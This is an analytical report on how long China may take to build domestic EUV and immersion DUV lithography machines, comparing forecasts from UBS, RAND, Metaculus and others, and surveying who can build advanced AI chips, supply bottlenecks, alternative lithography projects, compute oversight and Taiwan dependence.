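Skilled staff may matter most to how long a second supplier would take. Seven industry experts surveyed in 2021 by CSET, a Georgetown research centre, rated a shortage of people with technical know-how as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. They gave it about as much weight as investment, blueprints and access to inspection machines combined. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* estimated that 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for equipment makers abroad and that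 few returned. Former ASML engineers have since helped to build the Shenzhen prototype.

China also has more money at this stage than ASML had. The third phase of its national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its explicit targets. ASML's suppliers had to judge whether EUV would ever be profitable, whereas Chinese suppliers know that the state wants the machine and that chipmakers could need more than 100 a year.

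AI could shorten the work further. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can help write, and better simulation could replace some physical experiments. Engineers would still have to make the mirrors and run the machine for months to find out what breaks. The AI Futures Project considers the size of this effect very uncertain and does not estimate how many years AI would save.

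The reasons to expect delay mostly concern the later stages. Zeiss and TRUMPF were leaders in optics and lasers before EUV development began, while many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university research. Chinese firms also make less than 1 per cent of the photoresist that the country's DUV machines use. The owner of a Chinese scanner that needed Japanese resist would still be exposed to an export ban.

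A second supplier also needs customers willing to try its machines. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its fab. Government pressure has begun to change that, but SMIC has less experience than the firms that helped ASML. When a wafer is faulty, SMIC's engineers have to work out whether the new scanner or another step caused the fault, which is harder when yields are low. Export controls on inspection and etching tools add to the difficulty.

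### What other forecasters predicted

Other forecasters used different evidence. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS compared Chinese patents on light sources and lasers with ASML's and concluded that China was about where ASML stood in 2004. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave his view in a podcast interview. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of an American policy institute, asked the public for probabilities, as does the forecasting website Metaculus.

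| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| RAND crowd, November 2024 | Chinese immersion DUV machine capable of 140 wafers an hour before 2026 | 37% |
| RAND crowd, November 2024 | Chinese EUV machine capable of 90 wafers an hour before 2030 | 45% |
| Metaculus, around late 2025 | China manufactures EUV equipment | June 2027 (median) |
| Metaculus, around late 2025 | A Chinese fab uses EUV in volume production before 2033 | 90% |
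| Patel, March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV machines | By 2030 |
| Patel, March 2026 | Working EUV machines, but not many | By 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028–2031 |
| UBS, September 2026 | Chinese EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |

Patel's EUV forecast looks about a decade more optimistic than the AI Futures Project's, mostly because the two describe different milestones. He expects "working tools" by 2030, but he also said that ASML needed five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. Adding those years gives 2035 to 2037, close to the earliest dates in the June forecast. The AI Futures Project summarises his prediction as "pre-commercial" machines and notes that the term would fit all the EUV machines ASML had between 2006 and 2019.

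The DUV forecasts are harder to reconcile. Patel guessed that China might make around 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, but he called this a shot in the dark and did not say how many would be immersion machines or what they could print. UBS's range of two to five years, reported in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), is for immersion machines but is not specific to 7-nanometre production. A machine could sell well for making 28-nanometre chips and still lack the precision for repeated patterning at 7 nanometres.

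UBS's patent comparison is also weaker evidence about a whole machine than about the parts it covers. Laser patents do not show progress on mirrors, which are reportedly the weakest part of the Shenzhen prototype.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told a Dutch newspaper in December 2024 that the EUV ban would leave China's chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind, according to TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China’s Chip-Making to Lag* (2024). He gave the same figure in November 2026, as ifeng's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) reports. He has not forecast when China would build an EUV machine. The unchanged figure means either that his expected date for China to catch up has slipped by about two years or, if he is measuring the distance to a moving frontier, that China has kept pace without catching up. Fouquet also has reason to prefer a large number, since it reassures ASML's investors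 and weakens the case for stricter controls.

Frank Rohmund, who heads Zeiss's semiconductor business, was asked in September 2026 about a prediction that China would need 15 years to develop an EUV machine, and he called it reasonable, according to Kwon (2026), in *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"*. That would mean 2041. But he was responding to someone else's number and added that China's progress was hard to gauge, so his answer should not count as a separate estimate.

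Headlines have added to the confusion over dates. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, said in April 2026 that China could manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a high-volume system "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Star reported his remarks under the headline *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), but this decade ends about six years earlier.

### What the surveys asked

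In a 2021 survey, CSET asked experts when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry. One expert could take "internationally competitive" to mean exporting older machines and another could take it to mean matching ASML, so their answers are hard to compare with a forecast for one type of machine.

RAND's questions were much more precise. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) required about half the speed of ASML's latest model and excluded machines built only for research or demonstration. It did not require a particular node or yield, so a fast machine that printed poor chips might have qualified. The wording does not fully explain why a 45 per cent chance before 2030 is so much more optimistic than a range that begins in 2037. RAND did not score the answers, which gave participants less reason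 to be careful.

The deadline in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) has passed, and no Chinese machine is publicly known to have met the standard in time. Forecasters often grade such answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The crowd's forecast of 37 per cent scores (0.37 − 0)² ≈ 0.14, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

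In 2026 RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared this crowd with a panel that used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, consider the group's reasoning and revise their estimates. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). Because the EUV question runs to 2030, only the DUV forecasts can be checked so far, and one outcome is too few to rank the two methods.

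The Metaculus questions also differ in what would satisfy them. A single prototype might be enough for the one with a median of June 2027. The question about a Chinese fab using EUV before 2033 has no requirement about who built the machine, so an ASML machine would count if governments lifted the ban.

### Did the July 2026 deliveries refute the June forecast?

The June forecast gave the mid-2030s as its central estimate for 7-nanometre production at scale, and 2032 as the earliest date. A month later, ASML's share price fell more than 7 per cent in a day on news that a Shanghai company was producing immersion DUV machines. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters, though their dates were not for first deliveries. That same week James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, put 2038,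 the latest year in the June range, in the headline as the date for a viable 7-nanometre machine.

The company, Aishengna, had delivered its first five machines by 30 July, and they were entering validation for 28-nanometre production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). During validation, a fab runs test wafers to check whether the machine works reliably. Nobody has published the machine's speed or overlay error. Many critical components still come from Japan, and late deliveries limited production to about five machines this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

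The June forecast already allowed for most of this. It assumed that a Chinese machine comparable to one ASML first shipped in 2009 might enter production in 2027. ASML took another six to nine years to reach the 7-nanometre milestones, and adding that time to 2027 gives the same range as before, 2033 to 2036. If the machines delivered in 2026 are already comparable to the 2009 ASML machine, the range shifts one year earlier. The deliveries also show that Chinese chipmakers will now at least test a domestic scanner, which partly removes one reason for delay. Evidence that one of these machines had produced chips at a known yield would justify a much larger revision.

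### The trouble with one company's history

ASML is the only company to have brought EUV to production, so the 23 years it took may be unusually short or long. The ranges in the table reflect different choices of starting and finishing years within ASML's history and do not account for that uncertainty. A range of 2037 to 2039 is narrow only because both ends are based on ASML's experience.

Some of the time ASML took had little to do with lithography. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018 partly because its transistors and other processes were ready then, and there was no demand for such a process in 1988. SMIC already runs a 7-nanometre process on ASML's machines. A good enough Chinese scanner could therefore be used in an existing process, which is a reason to expect the DUV milestone sooner than the industry comparison implies.

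The method also assumes that a newcomer would eventually succeed, because it is based only on ASML, which did. Canon and Nikon both worked on EUV and gave up. If a newcomer had only a one-in-three chance of ever succeeding, there would be no year by which success was more likely than not. China's odds are probably better than that, because its government can keep paying for longer than a company's shareholders would.

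China's own record gives mixed evidence on how long a second supplier would take. ASML shipped its first commercial dry 193-nanometre machine in 1998 and its first immersion machine six years later. SMEE had a prototype of a comparable dry machine in 2011, but the immersion machine it announced in 2023 has never gone into use. Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked start-up founded in 2022, had an immersion machine on test at SMIC within about three years. Aishengna has absorbed engineers from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

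## Production data: who can build advanced computing hardware now

Building an AI accelerator requires designing the chip, manufacturing it, and making the tools and materials used to manufacture it. In late 2026, a dozen or more organisations can design one. Outside China, only three companies can manufacture its compute die in volume at 5 nanometres or below. No single company or country makes all the tools and materials.

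| Ability | Who has it in late 2026 | What they still need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Designing an accelerator | NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Huawei, start-ups such as Cerebras | Design software, a foundry, usually HBM and advanced packaging |
| Manufacturing compute dies at 5 nm or below | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | EUV machines and hundreds of other tools and materials |
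| Manufacturing slightly less dense dies without EUV | SMIC | Parts and service for its ASML machines |
| Making HBM in volume | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Much the same tools and materials as other fabs |
| Making EUV machines | ASML | Mirrors from Zeiss, lasers from TRUMPF, parts from thousands of other firms |

A newcomer can acquire design ability faster than any other capability because other companies sell it. Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek turn a customer's plan into a finished chip layout and arrange for a foundry to make the chip. OpenAI took this route in October 2025, when it announced it would develop accelerators with Broadcom.

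### Leading-edge fabs

TSMC reported revenue of $40.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). The 5-nanometre process brought in 33 per cent of wafer revenue, the 3-nanometre process 30 per cent and the new 2-nanometre process 3 per cent. AI and other high-performance computing accounted for 66 per cent of total revenue, and smartphones for 22 per cent.

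TSMC does not publish its wafer output by node, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. The company expected advanced packaging to bring in a low-teens percentage of its 2026 revenue, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of an earlier earnings call. If wafers brought in 87 per cent of revenue, 3-nanometre wafers earned about $10.5 billion in the quarter. At $20,000 a wafer, a price the press often reports but TSMC has not confirmed, that is about 175,000 wafers a month.

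The next table compares the newest processes. The capacity figures come from late-2025 estimates and company plans, so they show relative size better than actual output.

| Company | Newest process | Wafers a month | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 2 nm, in production since late 2025 | About 100,000 | Analysts' estimate for the end of 2026 |
| Samsung | 2 nm, in production since late 2025 | 21,000 | Counterpoint Research's projection for the end of 2026 |
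| Intel | 18A, comparable to 2 nm, in production since 2025 | About 40,000 | Reported capacity of its newest Arizona fab once fully equipped |
| Rapidus (Japan) | 2 nm, test transistors in 2025 | 25,000 | Planned, with production due to start in 2027 |

Outside designers cannot use all of this capacity. Intel needs most of its advanced output for its own processors. Samsung makes chips for other companies and won a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla in July 2025, but TrendForce put Samsung's share of world foundry revenue that autumn at about 7 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for TSMC.

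Changing foundries is also slow. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a designer needs about five years to learn the new process, make test chips and prepare capacity with the foundry. Wei has a reason to discourage customers from leaving, and five years is probably too long for a designer that only wants to use an existing process. But even that designer has to change its design, because each foundry's design kit applies only to its own processes.

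### Memory and packaging

Capacity figures can be especially misleading for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). South Korean press reports in late 2025 put Samsung's HBM lines at about 170,000 wafers a month and SK hynix's at a similar level. Yet in mid-2025 SK hynix had about four times Samsung's share of HBM sales. Samsung had the equipment but was slow to get its newest memory through NVIDIA's tests. A company that buys a memory line can therefore spend a year or more with little to sell.

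Buyers also reserve HBM far ahead. SK hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its 2026 output, and Micron said in December that it had agreed prices and volumes for all of its 2026 HBM.

For advanced packaging, the available figures are outside estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity:

- Mizuho Securities raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, according to TechNews's *對手看不到車尾燈！* (2026).
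- AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028.
- Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, relays market talk of the figure in the title.

The estimates agree that capacity will roughly double in about two years, but Wei said in July that packaging was tight enough to limit customers' growth. He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing Intel technology, because customers who package their chips elsewhere still buy TSMC's wafers. The shortage has given TSMC room to charge more, and a Tom's Hardware headline, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, suggests it may.

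Packaging should be easier to expand than EUV lithography. Chen puts the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, and several companies already package advanced chips.

### What a new fab costs and how long it takes

In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the extra money would probably pay for four or more plants, an average of no more than $25 billion each. Some of them will be packaging plants, and if those cost less than the average, the chip fabs will cost more than the average.

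TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, started construction in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024. TSMC already had a working 4-nanometre process in Taiwan to copy. Intel announced its Ohio site in January 2022 and planned to start production in 2025, but later moved the date to 2030 or 2031. The delay had more to do with Intel's finances and lack of customers than with construction.

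A company that also has to develop the process needs more time. TSMC estimates that developing its next full node, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. It can add capacity faster on an existing node, and is converting some of its 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, which a new company with no older fab could not do.

TSMC also has to keep investing. It raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, of which 10 to 20 per cent is for packaging, testing, mask-making and similar work. The full budget would pay for two or three new fabs at $25 billion each.

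### A newcomer with plenty of money

Suppose a well-funded company wants 100,000 accelerators of its own design. Each accelerator has eight HBM stacks and two compute dies of eight square centimetres each. About 65 dies fit on a wafer, and at a 70 per cent yield about 45 work. A packaging wafer holds about 16 finished units. The costs below are rough, and the calculation ignores packages that fail.

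| What it needs | Quantity | Approximate cost | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design, including software and licences | One | $600 million | No fixed limit |
| 3-nanometre wafers | 4,400 | $90 million | 2.5% of TSMC's estimated output for one month |
| CoWoS wafers | 6,250 | Not public | 5% of estimated capacity for one month |
| HBM stacks | 800,000 | $400 million at $500 each | Depends on what memory makers have already promised |

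A company can get a chip designed by hiring engineers, renting design software, licensing processor cores or using the free RISC-V instruction set, and paying Broadcom to complete the layout. This costs $6,000 per accelerator if the company makes 100,000 and $600 if it makes a million. A small buyer's chip therefore has to be much better than NVIDIA's, or much cheaper to make, to be worth designing.

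Even with enough money, the company will not get its wafers, memory and packaging immediately. It needs only a small amount of each by TSMC's standards, but all three must arrive at about the same time. If the memory is six months late, $90 million of wafers will sit in storage while newer accelerators come on the market.

TSMC will not sell its process recipes at any price, nor will ASML sell the drawings of its machines. A company that wanted to build its own EUV scanner could not buy the parts either. According to the AI Futures Project, ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from providing EUV components to anyone else.

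Governments also impose limits that depend on where the buyer is. A Chinese company cannot buy an EUV machine. A Gulf state could design an accelerator and have TSMC make it, but American rules may require a licence before the finished chips can enter the country. A US rule introduced in January 2025 also requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip. The designer can overcome this presumption by getting official approval, or by having an approved packager confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The second option is unavailable for an accelerator of the size in the example, which has far more transistors than that.

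A state that also wants its own fab can follow Japan's example. Rapidus started in 2022 with money from eight Japanese companies and transistor technology from IBM. It received its first EUV machine in December 2024, so a newcomer in a friendly country can buy one. Rapidus estimates that it needs about ¥5 trillion (more than $30 billion) to reach mass production, and the Japanese government has promised over half. If Rapidus meets its 2027 target, it will have reached mass production five years after it started. It would still have to find customers and improve its yields, and it would depend on ASML as much as TSMC does.

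### Why shortages favour the largest buyers

ASML planned to ship about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It intends to increase EUV capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85 machines. Another 30 per cent in 2028 would bring capacity to about 110. In October 2026 ASML said its planned supply would not meet demand in either year, and that it was looking for ways to exceed the 2028 figure. Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

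Zeiss's mirrors, which take about a year each to make, are a more likely constraint on ASML's production than factory space. ASML expects to meet demand without building new clean rooms.

A modest fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month, each with 20 EUV layers, needs about 20,000 exposures a day. At the rated speed and 90 per cent availability, that takes at least five EUV machines. It might take eight if the layers need more light than ASML assumes in its ratings. Eight machines would be about an eighth of ASML's 2026 output.

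TSMC told investors in July that it saw no bottleneck to its expansion because it plans with its suppliers well in advance. That statement and ASML's warning three months later could both be true if ASML fills TSMC's orders first and the shortage falls on its other customers. Neither company publishes how ASML allocates its machines.

Large buyers have advantages in a queue of this kind. They can commit earlier because they know they will find a use for the machines or chips. They also have more convincing evidence of demand than a start-up without a data centre. Wei said that customers' forecasts add up to more than TSMC believes, so the company checks the progress of their data centres, including the buildings and racks, before deciding how much to supply.

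The third advantage is a lower cost of capital. If a supplier wants $2 billion two years before delivery, a company whose investors require a 5 per cent annual return gives up about $205 million in returns by paying early, while a start-up whose investors require 15 per cent gives up about $645 million. NVIDIA reported more than $50 billion of supply commitments in late 2025, a sum that few competitors could risk. These commitments reserve capacity for NVIDIA and give its suppliers the confidence to build more.

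NVIDIA and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced capacity, but Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, has gained more of the 3-nanometre supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS packaging to rise in 2027 and NVIDIA's to fall. Capacity can therefore move between buyers, but the reported and expected gains go to other very large companies.

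### Technical routes around ASML

Canon and Substrate want to replace the ASML scanner that chipmakers use to print the finest patterns, while xLight wants to supply a part for it. If xLight succeeds, the scanner will become more productive, and chipmakers will depend on it as much as before.

| Project | Relation to ASML's scanner | Stage reached | Still to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon's nanoimprint | Replaces it | On sale since 2023, delivered to a research centre in 2024 | Volume production of advanced processors |
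| Substrate's X-ray lithography | Replaces it | Test patterns published in 2025 | A production machine with known speed and yield |
| xLight's free-electron laser | Supplies its light | In development, with federal support agreed in 2025 | A working source connected to a scanner |

Canon's machine presses a patterned template into liquid resist and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. It needs no projection optics and uses much less power than an EUV machine. Canon says the machine can print lines 14 nanometres wide, about as fine as standard EUV, and has said it costs far less than an EUV machine. Canon delivered one to the Texas Institute for Electronics in September 2024.

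Canon's nanoimprint template touches the resist, so a stray particle can damage both the pattern and the template, a problem similar to one that contact aligners had in the 1960s. The template must also carry the pattern at full size. Printing a 14-nanometre line requires a 14-nanometre line on the template, compared with 56 nanometres on an EUV mask. Memory chips have repeating patterns and spare cells, so they tolerate occasional defects better than processors do, and nanoimprint is more likely to succeed in memory first. Even if it did, Japanese export rules would probably stop Canon from selling the machine to advanced Chinese fabs.

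Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, uses a particle accelerator to produce X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than EUV light. In October 2025 it announced $100 million of funding and published images of features about 12 nanometres across. The images show that it can print a fine pattern, but not how fast it can do so or whether it can align dozens of layers. Substrate plans to run its own American foundry from 2028 instead of selling machines. It therefore wouldn't have to persuade a chipmaker to try an unproven scanner, but it would also have to develop a complete chipmaking process. The AI Futures Project considers Substrate more speculative than xLight.

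xLight, a Californian company, also uses a particle accelerator, but to generate EUV light and pipe it to several ASML scanners in the same fab. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department agreed to provide up to $150 million for a prototype. The attraction is a more powerful source, but ASML has already demonstrated 1,000 watts with its own technology, so xLight is competing with a moving target. A fab would also need a backup, because one failed accelerator could stop every scanner connected to it. ASML would have to cooperate by adapting its scanners.

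Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on another accelerator-based source and have reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan. Unlike xLight, they could not connect it to a new ASML scanner, so China would also need its own mirrors and stages.

None of these projects is likely to add a second source of advanced lithography before 2030. Canon's is the closest to production, but chipmakers have had decades to test nanoimprint and still have not adopted it for advanced processors.

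### Oversight of AI computing

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that the concentration of suppliers can help governments oversee AI. Large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply particular buyers, and chips are easy to count. *Artificial Intelligence* summarises these points and adds that few companies make the chips. A government that wants to know who is building very large AI systems can therefore start with a few suppliers instead of inspecting every data centre.

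Some evidence suggests that this works. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 after a single rule change, and it still has trouble making enough accelerators. The foundry rule of January 2025 relies on chipmakers to check who is ordering AI chips. TSMC visits data centres for commercial reasons, but its visits show that a supplier can also learn a lot about where its chips go.

The best objection is that concentration did not stop TSMC from making Huawei's dies for a Chinese intermediary. That one failure of oversight may have given Huawei at least five times as many dies as the top US export-control official thought the company could make itself in 2025. Buyers can also resell chips, or rent out access to them over the internet, without the foundry knowing.

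The tightened rule was a response to this failure, and it would have been harder to enforce with fifty foundries than with three. Concentration makes oversight easier, but governments still have to use that advantage well. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that controls on computing could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

### Unequal access and private power

Other researchers object to who makes the decisions. Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues held a two-day workshop in Europe in early 2025 with 18 experts, nine from industry, five from universities and four from policy. Groups mapped the supply chain's problems, rated how likely and serious they were, and then described a better industry and how to reach it. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) reports that participants called the industry "monopolistic by design" and said that capital costs and export restrictions shut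 out smaller and poorer countries. They proposed joint research funding, exchanges of experts and rules requiring companies to share knowledge.

The workshop recorded what these experts believe and did not estimate how many countries would make chips without the barriers to entry. Most participants lived in Germany or elsewhere in Europe, so it also provides little evidence of how people in the excluded countries see the problem. Its proposals do the least to address the highest barriers. For example, a research grant can train chip designers but cannot pay for a $25 billion fab.

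Prices offer more direct evidence of market power. TSMC's gross margin of 67.7 per cent means it charges about three times what its products cost to make. Wei said he envied a memory maker's 86 per cent margin, which implies a price seven times the production cost. He also said TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive. If he is right that TSMC could do this, its customers are relying on its restraint. High margins also reflect research costs and a temporary shortage, so they do not prove that prices are unfair.

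The large cloud companies in turn have power over smaller AI developers. Marciniak points out that the cloud companies can reserve scarce processors, spread their costs over many services and supply firms they compete with. *Artificial Intelligence* adds that American competition authorities can do little about the most concentrated steps in the supply chain, because the suppliers are abroad.

The strongest counterargument is that people can use AI without owning chips, let alone making them. Marciniak acknowledges that rented computing, cheaper models and downloadable models have lowered some barriers. But the companies that train these models still need large numbers of accelerators. Renting accelerators is enough for most users but not for those who want independence, since a country that rents them can lose access when the owner or its government changes the terms.

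### Dependence on Taiwan

Concentration also makes production fragile, and Taiwan is the largest single risk. The island has frequent earthquakes and imports nearly all its energy. The Chinese government claims it and has not ruled out using force. TSMC intends to make a significant share of its 2-nanometre chips in Arizona, but Taiwan will remain its main base. The company is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years.

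Economic research suggests that the losses would spread widely. A study of natural disasters by Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), cited in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that disruption to a supplier hurt its customers most when the input was specialised and hard to replace. Advanced processors fit that description. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output. That figure includes much more than chips, and there is no comparable event to test it against.

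The disruptions so far have been much milder. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had most of its equipment working again within a day, and its losses were small for a company of its size. This is good evidence that its fabs can withstand earthquakes, but almost no evidence of how they would fare in a blockade lasting months. Some people argue that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips deters an attack, so moving production away could make war more likely. This argument is hard to assess because China has many other reasons to attack or to hold back.

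Spreading production across countries costs money. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later. On quarterly revenue of $40 billion, 3 points is $1.2 billion. The Arnez-Jordan workshop also warned that duplicate fabs use more water and energy and lose some of the benefits of specialisation. TSMC's customers and the American government evidently think a more secure supply is worth these drawbacks.

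TSMC's Arizona site also provides only partial insurance. A processor made there may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging until enough American packaging plants open. Nor does a second TSMC site reduce dependence on sole suppliers earlier in the supply chain. In January 2022 a fire damaged part of an ASML factory in Berlin that made the clamps that hold wafers in EUV machines. ASML avoided a serious loss of output, but if it had failed to do so, chipmakers would have had nowhere else to buy the machines.
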